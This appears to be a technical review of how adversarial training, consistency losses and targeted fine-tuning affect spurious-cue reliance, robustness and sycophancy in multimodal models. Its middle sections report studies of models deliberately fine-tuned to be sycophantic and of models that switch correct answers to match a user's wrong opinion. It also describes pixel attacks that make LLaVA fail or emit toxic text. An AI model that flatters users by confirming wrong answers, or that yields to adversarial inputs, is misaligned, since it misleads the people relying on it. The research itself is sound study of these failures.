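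Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature that nearly always has the same value. A weight of 1 on the core feature predicts well, and so does a weight of 0.5 on each. The table gives the damage from the worst noise, as a multiple of *ε*:

| Weights | ℓ₁ limit | ℓ₂ limit | ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1, spurious 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Core 0.5, spurious 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Core 0, spurious 0.5, if spurious values are twice as large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

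With an ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ limit, using both features reduces the damage because the adversary has to divide its budget between them. With an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary can change every feature by the full radius, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce the damage, and the model can rely on the more accurate core feature. The last row is the exception because, when the spurious feature has larger values, a smaller weight on it gives the same prediction and the same noise does less damage.

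In Moayeri and colleagues' simulations with two core and three spurious features, reliance on the spurious features grew with the radius under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ noise, but under ℓ∞ noise only when they scaled those features up. When they then broke the correlations, performance consistently fell more for models that could use all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

They also tested 20 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with adversarial pixel noise, ten with an ℓ₂ limit and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. The ImageNet-9 test pastes objects onto new backgrounds, from the same class or a random one, and the difference in accuracy measures how much a model uses the background. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger difference than ordinary models. The ResNet-50 trained with the strongest ℓ₂ noise lost 18.9% of its accuracy when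 the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, where most training pictures show water birds over water and land birds over land, all ten ℓ₂ models and six ℓ∞ models depended more on the background.

Strong noise also made these models worse at recognising objects in general, which could itself make them rely more on the background. The same ResNet-50 scored 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 75.8% when trained without noise. Moayeri and colleagues partly controlled for this. On photographs where both object and background were blurred or otherwise degraded, the noise-trained models lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their general weakness. They lost more than that on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. So ℓ₂ noise does seem to increase reliance on the background, while the evidence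 for ℓ∞ noise is nearly evenly balanced. In a further set of wider networks, some ℓ∞ models seemed to use the background less.

The theory assumes that core and spurious features are completely separate, which Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue within a photograph. The assumption fits image and text embeddings better, at least until attention mixes them. These embeddings may also differ in scale, since they come from different networks. If they do, adding ℓ∞ noise to both would make the model rely more on the input with the larger values, whether or not the task needs that input.

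Among multimodal methods, this argument should apply most to VILLA, because VILLA adds noise to both inputs and limits the noise's overall length, as in the ℓ₂ case. But its mixed results against plain UNITER don't clearly show that the noise strengthened misleading links.

### What a modality mask changes

Cai and colleagues use an ℓ∞ limit and confine the noise to the input that the task doesn't need. A linear model shows why the mask matters. Let the margin be the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and suppose it is a sum of the relevant and irrelevant features with weights *w*ᵢ. By the same reasoning as for the rise in the loss, the worst noise within a radius *ε* lowers the margin by

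*ε* · Σ |*w*ᵢ|, summed over the features that the noise can reach.

With a radius of 0.1, different ways of dividing the weight give these results:

| Sum of absolute weights, relevant input | Sum of absolute weights, irrelevant input | Fall in margin, no mask | Fall in margin, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without the mask, moving weight to the relevant input does not reduce the penalty. In the first row, two thirds of the penalty falls on weights the model should keep. With the mask, the whole penalty falls on the irrelevant input, and the model can avoid it by using only the relevant one.

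The mask also removes the exception for scale. Suppose the irrelevant features are twice as large, so that weights on them summing to 1.5 have the same effect as weights summing to 3 on the relevant input. If the model relies on the irrelevant features, the noise can shift its output by up to 0.15, with or without the mask. If it relies on the relevant input, the noise can shift its output by up to 0.3 without the mask, so training favors the irrelevant features. With the mask, the shift for the relevant input is zero, so training favors that input instead. The same holds for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ noise, because the mask prevents the adversary from changing the relevant features. In a linear model with a single task, masked noise therefore cannot increase reliance on irrelevant features in the way that Moayeri and colleagues describe. However, it does not address misleading cues within the relevant input,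 such as a photograph's background.

The argument needs an extra step for a model that does several tasks. Cai and colleagues train one model on both photograph questions, with noise added to the text, and written questions, with noise added to the image. A linear model would have to use the same weights for both tasks. With equal numbers of each, the two penalties would average to exactly the penalty from unmasked noise at half the radius, and the benefit of the mask would disappear. The mask helps only if the model can weight its inputs differently depending on the question. A deep network can do that, because its attention weights depend on the question, but the linear analysis doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to.

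For a deep network, the linear argument also holds only close to a given input. The search radius of 0.001 is almost certainly too small to turn one word's embedding into another's, so the search never shows the model a different meaning, and a false sentence can still mislead the model.

A small radius should also limit the harm, since the unwanted reliance in Moayeri and colleagues' simulations grew with *ε*. But the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Cai and colleagues trained without the mask suggests that even small noise can make a model easier to distract with some images. An app screenshot lowered the model's score on written science questions by 12.2 points before training and by 16.8 points afterwards. The loss from an unrelated photograph shrank, so the model did not become more distractible in general, but the linear argument gives reason to fear the kind of increase seen with screenshots.

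### Adversarial training against pixel noise

Researchers also train multimodal models on adversarial noise for a different purpose, to resist attackers who alter an image's pixels. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, do this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each step of instruction tuning, they search for pixel noise that raises the loss and train the projector and language model on the noisy image.

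For misleading links, this applies the mask the wrong way round, because the noise changes the picture, which most of the questions require, and leaves the text unchanged. With the weights from the first row of the table above, the margin would fall by 0.2, all of it through the relevant input. The simplest way for a model to become fully robust to pixel noise is to ignore the picture and answer from the question.

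Their main results are below. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people, and the question score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four datasets. The attack is the strongest they used.

| Version of LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
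| Standard encoder, adversarial training | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Robust encoder, adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The robust encoder had already been adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned images. With the standard encoder, adversarial training nearly halved the caption score on clean pictures and gave no protection. Malik and colleagues conclude that training the rest of the model cannot help if the visual features are fragile. Here too, noise on a relevant input did damage, but that noise was in the pixels and was large enough to wreck the encoder's output, so small noise in the embeddings would not necessarily do the same.

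The main experiments measure resistance to pixel noise and how often altered images lead the model to produce toxic text. None of them tests misleading links by adding a false caption or an unusual background. The table does contain one indirect hint that adversarial training may make the model rely more on text. Under attack, the training improved the question score by about a sixth and the caption score by about a twentieth. A model can guess the answers to many questions without seeing the picture, but it can hardly guess a caption, so part of the gain on questions may come from more guessing. This is weak evidence because the two scores are on different scales, and the captions show that the model still uses the picture. Asking the same questions with a blank image before and after the training would show whether the model had come to rely more on the text.

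### When a consistency loss preserves a mistake

A consistency loss rewards two predictions for agreeing, even when both are wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this problem in text-only language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to have a specific fault, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, and checked whether the fault became more or less common.

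One of the faults was a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. In the data that created it, mentions of the ambiance were associated with sentiment scores of 3 or 4, and the test data reversed this relationship. If consistency training entrenched such shortcuts, the models should have made more errors afterwards. For the five methods in which the model generates its own training labels, the error rate fell in half of the 173 runs, as expected by chance, and changed by less than four points on average.

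The other two methods are closer to the consistency loss in this field, because they pair a clean prompt with a version that contains a biasing cue. One trains the model to answer the biased prompt as it answered the clean one. This reduced the error rate by 13.2 points on average, and 14 of 20 runs improved. The other, which matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts, increased the error rate by 9.5 points, and 6 of 20 runs improved. Neither result is firm, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

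The claim in the study's title is based mainly on results for a different fault, sycophancy. The models had learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed to a problem about greatest common divisors. Consistency training reduced this in only a quarter of 174 runs, and matching activations made it 18.8 points more common. Africa and Mani point out that their models were already sycophantic on the clean prompts, so the models learned to copy sycophantic answers. Earlier work applied the same two methods to ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound, and found that sycophancy decreased.

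The lesson for images and text is that a consistency loss is only as good as the prediction on the original input. If a model takes a teapot for a vase even without a caption, the loss trains it to say "vase" with a caption too. The main loss pulls the other way, because it uses the right label, and the balance between them is easy to work out. Suppose the original prediction *p* stays fixed, and let *y* be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The prediction for the altered input that minimises the main loss plus *λ* times the KL penalty is

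*q* = (*y* + *λ*·*p*) / (1 + *λ*)

If the model gives "teapot" a probability of only 0.1 on the original photograph, a weight *λ* of 0.01 lowers the ideal prediction for the altered copy from 1 to 0.991, and a weight of 1 lowers it to 0.55. Training also corrects the original prediction, so even 0.55 overstates the problem. The methods that Africa and Mani tested lack this safeguard, because their targets come from the model rather than a person. Entrenchment looks like a minor risk at the weight Cai and colleagues use. However, the same tiny weight made an unexplained difference of up to 89 points for InstructBLIP, so its effects are evidently not always small.

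The safeguard fails if the label is wrong, which happens when an edit changes the right answer without anyone noticing. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested this with an image classifier that tells water birds from land birds. Some of the training edits replaced the bird with one of the other kind but kept the old label. When these made up 10% of the edits, accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was 96.9% without a consistency loss and 85.9% with one. This makes sense because the consistency loss trains the model to give the same answer before and after an edit, and it can only do that here by ignoring the bird.

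This risk is small for false captions but much larger for edited pictures. Alavi also trained an adversary to find damaging edits, using CLIP to check whether the object was still recognisable. The adversary learned to paint over the object, and 79% to 92% of those edits passed the check. Bao and colleagues check their image editor's output more strictly, but edits that make the original answer wrong can still get through. They do not use a consistency loss, and Alavi's results are a reason to audit the edits before adding one.

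### Removing one cue can expose another

A model may use several misleading cues at once, and augmentation usually targets only the ones that somebody has noticed. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to see what happens to the rest. Each picture shows a car, and the task is to classify it as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training data, the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time.

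The table shows how accuracy changes when one or both cues point to the wrong type, in percentage points relative to pictures like those in training:

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Reweighting by background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Reweighting by object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Augmentation that alters the cues (CF+F) | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
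| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

The reweighting method, group DRO, uses labels for one of the cues to give more weight to the kinds of picture on which the model does worst. It nearly eliminated the damage from that cue but more than doubled the damage from the other. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, almost tripled the damage from a misleading background.

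The evidence about augmentation aimed at a particular cue is weaker than the title suggests. CF+F increased the damage from backgrounds by 0.7 points, but it cut the damage from both cues together by 50 points. Li and colleagues also found that ImageNet classifiers associate watermarks with cartons, because many carton photographs in the training data carry one. Augmentation that changes the texture of pictures raised one measure of this reliance from 30 to 36 points. That measure uses only the 50 test pictures in the carton class, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Across all classes, the accuracy lost to a watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

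CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, links the watermark to text about cartons. Adding a watermark to photographs of cartons raised the accuracy of three versions of CLIP on those photographs by 12 to 16 points. This shows that models trained on images and text can use such cues, but Li and colleagues did not try to remove the link from CLIP, so they did not test whether removing one link strengthens another.

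Alavi offers an explanation in which the model never comes to rely more on the remaining cue. In a simple linear model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the margin if it points to the right answer and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. Suppose that a teapot's own appearance contributes 1, a caption 2 and the background 1.5. Training the model to ignore captions then has these effects on the margin:

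| Caption | Background | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Typical | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| True | Misleading | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| False | Typical | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| False | Misleading | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The second row changes from right to wrong because the true caption no longer outweighs the background, which counts for exactly as much as before. In the worst case, where both cues are misleading, the margin improves. Alavi proves that, in general, covering another cue in the model never lowers worst-case accuracy but can lower accuracy for particular combinations of cues. Group DRO's results on UrbanCars fit this pattern, with more damage from the neglected cue alone and less from both together. CutMix's results do not, since it did worse even when both cues misled the model. It appears to have strengthened the reliance on backgrounds.

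Results on real photographs are similar. In a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, augmenting against backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled. Augmenting against watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background misled. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with background augmentation, to 85.8% with watermark augmentation, and to 98.2% when the training covered both. The average changes went in the same direction for CLIP's vision encoder. The loss was larger in a harder test with eight artificial cues, where covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four misled.

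Leftover cues also make bad edits more harmful. Edits that change the right answer but keep the old label teach the model that the object itself is unreliable, so it depends more on whatever cue remains. In Alavi's linear model with equally common classes, the largest tolerable fraction of such edits is (*p* − *s*)/(2*p* − 1), where *p* is how often the object's appearance indicates the right label and *s* is the same for a single remaining cue. If *p* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.9, the limit is 5.6%, and it rises to 50% when no cue is left (*s* = 0.5). The bird pictures were at least this sensitive. When the training covered only backgrounds, making 5% of the edits bad cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%.

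The best way to address this problem is to cover several cues together. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer on each kind of augmentation. It also trains a classifier to recognise which kind of change an image contains and weight the layers accordingly. The method reduced all three kinds of damage on UrbanCars and lost less than a point of ordinary accuracy. But it works only for cues that someone has listed, so a model trained to ignore captions could still depend on pairings within the image that nobody has looked for.

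An experimenter could test for this in a multimodal model with SpurLens, which finds photographs with and without the things that usually appear alongside an object. The experimenter would compare accuracy on the two groups before and after training the model to resist false captions, once with true captions and once with no captions. If the training only removes the help that captions gave, accuracy on photographs without the usual surrounding things should fall when there is a true caption and stay the same when there is none. If accuracy on those photographs also falls without a caption, the training has made the model more dependent on the surrounding things.

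## What the training costs in accuracy and in proper use of both inputs

Training against misleading inputs can make a model worse at ordinary questions even if it strengthens no misleading link. Cai and colleagues saw this on visual questions when they removed the modality mask, and Deng and colleagues needed matching and text-only samples to keep their models using text. A model can also resist misleading inputs without good judgement. It can resist false captions by ignoring all captions. Similarly, a model that stops saying "yellow" for every banana may have learned only that the obvious answer tends to be wrong. On a test with only misleading inputs, such a model scores as well as one that looks at the picture.

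### Misleading cues from GPT-4o's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, provide the fullest figures on this cost. They did not guess which cues might mislead a model. They started from GPT-4o's mistakes on four existing sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures and narrowed them down:

1. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrongly.
2. They asked GPT-4o which misleading cues could explain each mistake. This left 1,717 candidates.
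3. People checked and refined the explanations and kept 194.
4. For each of these, GPT-4o described two new scenes with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, made ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
5. They kept a cue if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points higher on the pictures without it. This left 124.

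For example, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

The last step is a real control, which *MM-SPUBENCH* lacks, but a 30-point gap is only three pictures out of ten. If a cue had no effect and a model got half the pictures right either way, such a gap would appear by chance 13% of the time. At least one of three independent models would show it 35% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, chance can't explain the whole set, but some of the cues probably passed by chance.

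The 124 cues also mislead the model in different ways. In about a third, an object often accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone walking. In a slightly larger group, the model relies on the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a figure jumping in the centre, and overlooks someone sitting in the corner. Others involve lookalikes, such as a mannequin that resembles a person. The ski poles are a clear case of a learned pairing, but overlooking a small figure seems more like a failure of perception.

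### What the fine-tuning gained and lost

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 70% of the cues, used 10% to choose the best point in training, and tested on the remaining 20%, or 25 cues. They divided the data by cue, so a model tested on umbrellas had not been trained on any of the umbrella pictures. They repeated this with five random divisions. They trained with LoRA for up to ten passes through the data and, unlike Cai and colleagues, also changed the vision encoder.

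The table shows accuracy on the original photographs and the synthetic pictures for the held-out cues, and on ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four sources:

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-11B, photographs | Synthetic | Ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, photographs | Synthetic | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 39.2 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 81.2 |
| Original photographs with cues | 59.2 | 60.5 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 81.4 |
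| Synthetic pictures with cues | 80.0 | 79.1 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 79.8 |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 74.5 |

Training on the synthetic pictures roughly doubled both models' accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar cues, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 16.6 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions instead lowered that accuracy by about two points at most, so the drop comes from the misleading samples and not from fine-tuning itself.

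Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the lost accuracy for each model, but it reduced the gain on photographs with cues from 38 to 30 points for Llama and from 43 to 30 for Qwen. Training on the original photographs improved Qwen by ten points without losing accuracy, though only about 87 were available for training, a tenth of the number of synthetic pictures.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of cues the training set covered from 0% to 100%, keeping its size fixed by filling the rest with ordinary questions. As the share rose, both models got better on held-out cues and worse on ordinary questions. They conclude that more diverse cues improve generalisation. But the number of different cues and the proportion of misleading samples rose together, so either could explain the improvement. Varying only the number of cues, with the proportion kept at half, would test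 whether diversity itself helps.

### Looking harder or avoiding the obvious answer

Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for their ordinary accuracy, so accuracy falls when training penalises the shortcuts. This is plausible because umbrellas, for example, are usually a sign of rain, and a model that ignores them loses a useful clue when the sky is out of frame.

But the tempting option is wrong in every misleading sample, so a model could do well on these samples by learning a simpler rule, which is to reject the option that looks right at first and choose another. This would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

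The habit could account for nearly the whole score. Random guessing would get 40.7% of the questions right. If every question has either two or four options, about 63% must have two. A model that always rejected the tempting option and guessed among the rest would get all of the two-option questions right and a third of the others:

0.63 · 1 + 0.37 · ⅓ ≈ 0.75

The models trained on synthetic pictures scored between 75.6% and 80.0%. These scores are not good evidence for Yang and colleagues' suggestion that the models learned to attend to the whole scene.

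The models can't have rejected the obvious answer every time, though. If Llama had always rejected the answer it used to give, it would have got at most 27% of the ordinary questions right, but it got 56.8%. It may reject the obvious answer only when something in the picture stands out, or only when it is unsure.

One of their other results counts against the idea that ordinary accuracy depends on shortcuts. They tried a prompt that asks the model to describe possible misleading features and then answer without using them. Qwen's accuracy on all 124 photographs rose from 37.9% to 51.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions went from 70.2% to 72.2%. GPT-4o gained 26 points on the photographs and lost two on ordinary questions. If the shortcuts were essential, gains of this size should have cost more. (Small differences here mean little, since Qwen's ordinary accuracy before the warning is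 almost ten points lower than in the main results.)

Pictures in which the tempting option is right would separate the two explanations:

| Picture | Relies on the umbrella | Rejects the obvious answer | Goes by the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in sunshine | wrong | right | right |
| Umbrella in visible rain | right | wrong | right |
| Umbrella in rain, with no sky or rain visible | right | wrong | has to guess |

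SpuriVerse trains and tests on the first row. The trained models could be tested on the other two rows without new training. If Yang and colleagues are right, the models should do well on the second row and lose accuracy only on the third. If the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, they should fail on the second row too. A stronger test would train models on equal numbers of examples from the first two rows, so that rejecting "rainy" is wrong half the time. If accuracy on ordinary questions still fell, that would support the view that models need the shortcuts.

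Yang and colleagues made synthetic pictures without cues, but they also don't report training a model on them. That control would show how much of the gain came from practice on generated pictures and their questions.

The starting scores are low partly because the original photographs include only ones that GPT-4o got wrong. Its 15.3% on them is therefore a poor measure of how often such cues mislead it in practice. It scored 47.0% on the synthetic pictures, which were not selected individually for its mistakes. Other models start below the guessing rate at least partly because they make similar mistakes. Any training that makes a model's mistakes less like GPT-4o's could then raise its score, which may be why training on ordinary questions alone raised Llama's score on the photographs by seven points.

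The exact size of Llama's gain is uncertain as well. In the published version, Yang and colleagues report 25.3% for the untrained model on all 124 photographs, but its average over the random test splits is still 41.6%. Random splitting is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt.

### Resistance that turns into stubbornness

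In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured distrust more directly. They asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures and added a hesitant opinion from the user, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of right answers that a wrong opinion turns wrong. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that a right opinion turns right. A model with good judgement has a low sycophancy rate and a high correction rate.

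| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B, sycophancy | Qwen2-VL-7B, correction | LLaVA-1.5-7B, sycophancy | LLaVA-1.5-7B, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 34.4% | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning against misleading opinions | 0.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning with a reflection step | 3.5% | 28.9% | 6.6% | 25.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on misleading opinions, with the right answer as the target, nearly eliminated sycophancy. But it also made the models ignore almost every correction, so they had learned to stick to their first answer. An alternative method trains the model on both misleading and helpful opinions. The model describes the picture, considers which kind of opinion it has been given, and then answers. A version without the middle step had a correction rate of only 10.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B, so the written reflection seems to matter, but it made answering take about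 three and a half times as long.

Whether stubbornness is worth it depends on how often the added opinions are right. Suppose Qwen2-VL-7B gets 80% of the questions right without an opinion, and a share *r* of the opinions are right. Following opinions then changes its accuracy by

0.2 · *r* · (correction rate) − 0.8 · (1 − *r*) · (sycophancy rate)

With the rates in the table, the untrained model does better than the stubborn one once *r* exceeds about 64%, and the model with the reflection step does so once *r* exceeds 34%. Most captions people attach to pictures are presumably true, so a model trained only on false ones could easily become less accurate in use.

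### When true text lowers accuracy

Current models differ in what they do even with true text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested six of them on 499 generated pictures of unusual scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question for each picture, a true sentence about the scene and a false one that describes a more typical scene. Another model graded the answers. Accuracy in percent:

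| Model | No text | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 44.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 29.3 | 52.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 60.1 | 77.8 |

True text lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Thinking by 8 to 14 points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 21. Lai and Huang say that text contaminates the visual reasoning of some models and supports that of others. Training every model to ignore text would deprive the second group of that support.

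In the false-text column, GPT-5.1's accuracy drops sharply, as expected, and it adopts the false claim in 92% of cases. But the other five models all do better with a false sentence than with a true one or none, which is hard to explain if image and text simply compete to determine the answer.

The drop with true text may come from the wording of the questions and not from misuse of good evidence. One question asks what food is *usually* heated in a microwave, and the right answer is "ice cream" because that is what the picture shows, though "leftovers" would also be a sensible reply. Prompts that include text also tell the model to give priority to the image if the two conflict. A false sentence creates a conflict, which hints that the question is about this particular picture, but with a true sentence the model may just answer the question as asked. Lai and Huang also acknowledge that nobody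 separately checked the true sentences.

The results also depend heavily on which model writes the text. When GPT-4o wrote the text for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with false sentences and 93.0% with true ones, and the latter was the highest score with true text among the four models retested. A model's response to one generator's captions is therefore a poor guide to how much it should rely on captions in general.

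A two-call method that requires no training did well on the main test. The model first describes the picture without seeing the added text, then weighs that description against the text in a second call. This raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 84.2% with false text and 79.4% with true text, but took about one and a half times as long. Part of the gain may come from the second prompt, where the model is told to answer for this picture and not for what is typical. Hiding the text also helped GPT-5.1, which got only 63.7% with false text when the first call included the text. For Kimi-K2.5, hiding it lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 58.8%.

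### Whether models favour text at all

Training a model to distrust text makes sense only if it trusts text too much. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that the 13 models they tested had no general tendency to do so. They asked each model every factual question five times and kept the questions it answered the same way every time. They then showed it a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as a picture of the same text.

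They measure the difference with a gap:

*G* = 100 · (*I* − *T*) / (*I* + *T*)

*I* is how often the model gives the answer in the picture, and *T* is how often it gives the answer in the text. If *I* is 60% and *T* is 40%, the gap *G* is 20. A positive gap means that the model follows pictures more than text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 43 on ConflictQA, one of the two datasets. The smaller LLaVA model had a gap of −9, and most of the other open models were within five points of zero.

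They also gave models two false passages with different answers, one as text and one as a picture. For many models, the order of the passages mattered more than their form. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −69 when the picture came first and +74 when the text came first. The underlying rates imply that it followed the last passage about three quarters of the time. On ConflictQA, eight of the 13 models switched their preferred form when the order changed. An apparent preference for text can therefore be partly a preference for the latest input, which training a model to rely less on text would not address.

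Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the gap before and after each:

| Remedy | Picture first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to consider both sources | −69.0 → −17.5 | 73.8 → 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on conflicting evidence | −69.0 → −67.1 | 73.8 → 52.0 |
| Preference training | −68.9 → −88.1 | 68.5 → 65.6 |

They consider fine-tuning the most effective remedy. For this model, though, the prompt brought the gap closer to zero than fine-tuning did, whether the picture or the text came first. They argue against prompting because it made GPT-5.4 less balanced, raising its gap from 2 to 71 with the picture first and from 63 to 80 with the text first. They did not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so the two remedies can't be compared on that model.

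A gap of zero is the wrong goal here because both passages are false. A good model would follow neither, but a model that followed each half the time would also have a gap of zero. How often the model follows good and bad evidence is more informative than the gap. Fine-tuning reduced how often it followed a single misleading picture from 92.9% to 83.3%, and increased how often it followed reliable pictures from 80.4% to 83.9%.

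This pattern is consistent with better judgement, which is surprising because none of the training passages was reliable. The training set had 1,834 false passages, for which the right answer was the original fact, and 786 pairs in which the image and the claim contradict each other. But the effect is small. The model still followed five out of six misleading pictures, and the rise for reliable pictures may amount to only two questions, since the reported figures exactly match 45 and 47 out of 56.

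Preference training, which rewards a model for favouring one answer over another, seems to produce something more like distrust of pictures. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing the original fact over the answer in a misleading picture. After this training, the model followed false text more than before when the text came last. The misleading evidence in training was always a picture, so the model may have learned to avoid pictures in general. Adjusting the model's internal activations to favour text had a similar effect. All of the evidence in these experiments consisted of written passages, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

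### A test that separates judgement from distrust

*CARGO-VL* (2026) describes a test design that would help with most of these ambiguities. It presents each case in four versions: image and text both right, only the image right, only the text right, and both wrong. The model should follow whichever source is right, and decline to answer if neither is. Scoring the four versions together exposes fixed habits:

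| Habit | Both right | Only image right | Only text right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Ignores the text | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Weighs both | right | right | right | declines to answer |

The misleading descriptions that Cai and colleagues use belong in the second column. Extending their tests to the third column would require new questions, because in photo labelling the picture is right by definition. A test could pair a question about a shop's opening hours with an old photograph of the sign on its door and a caption that gives the new times.
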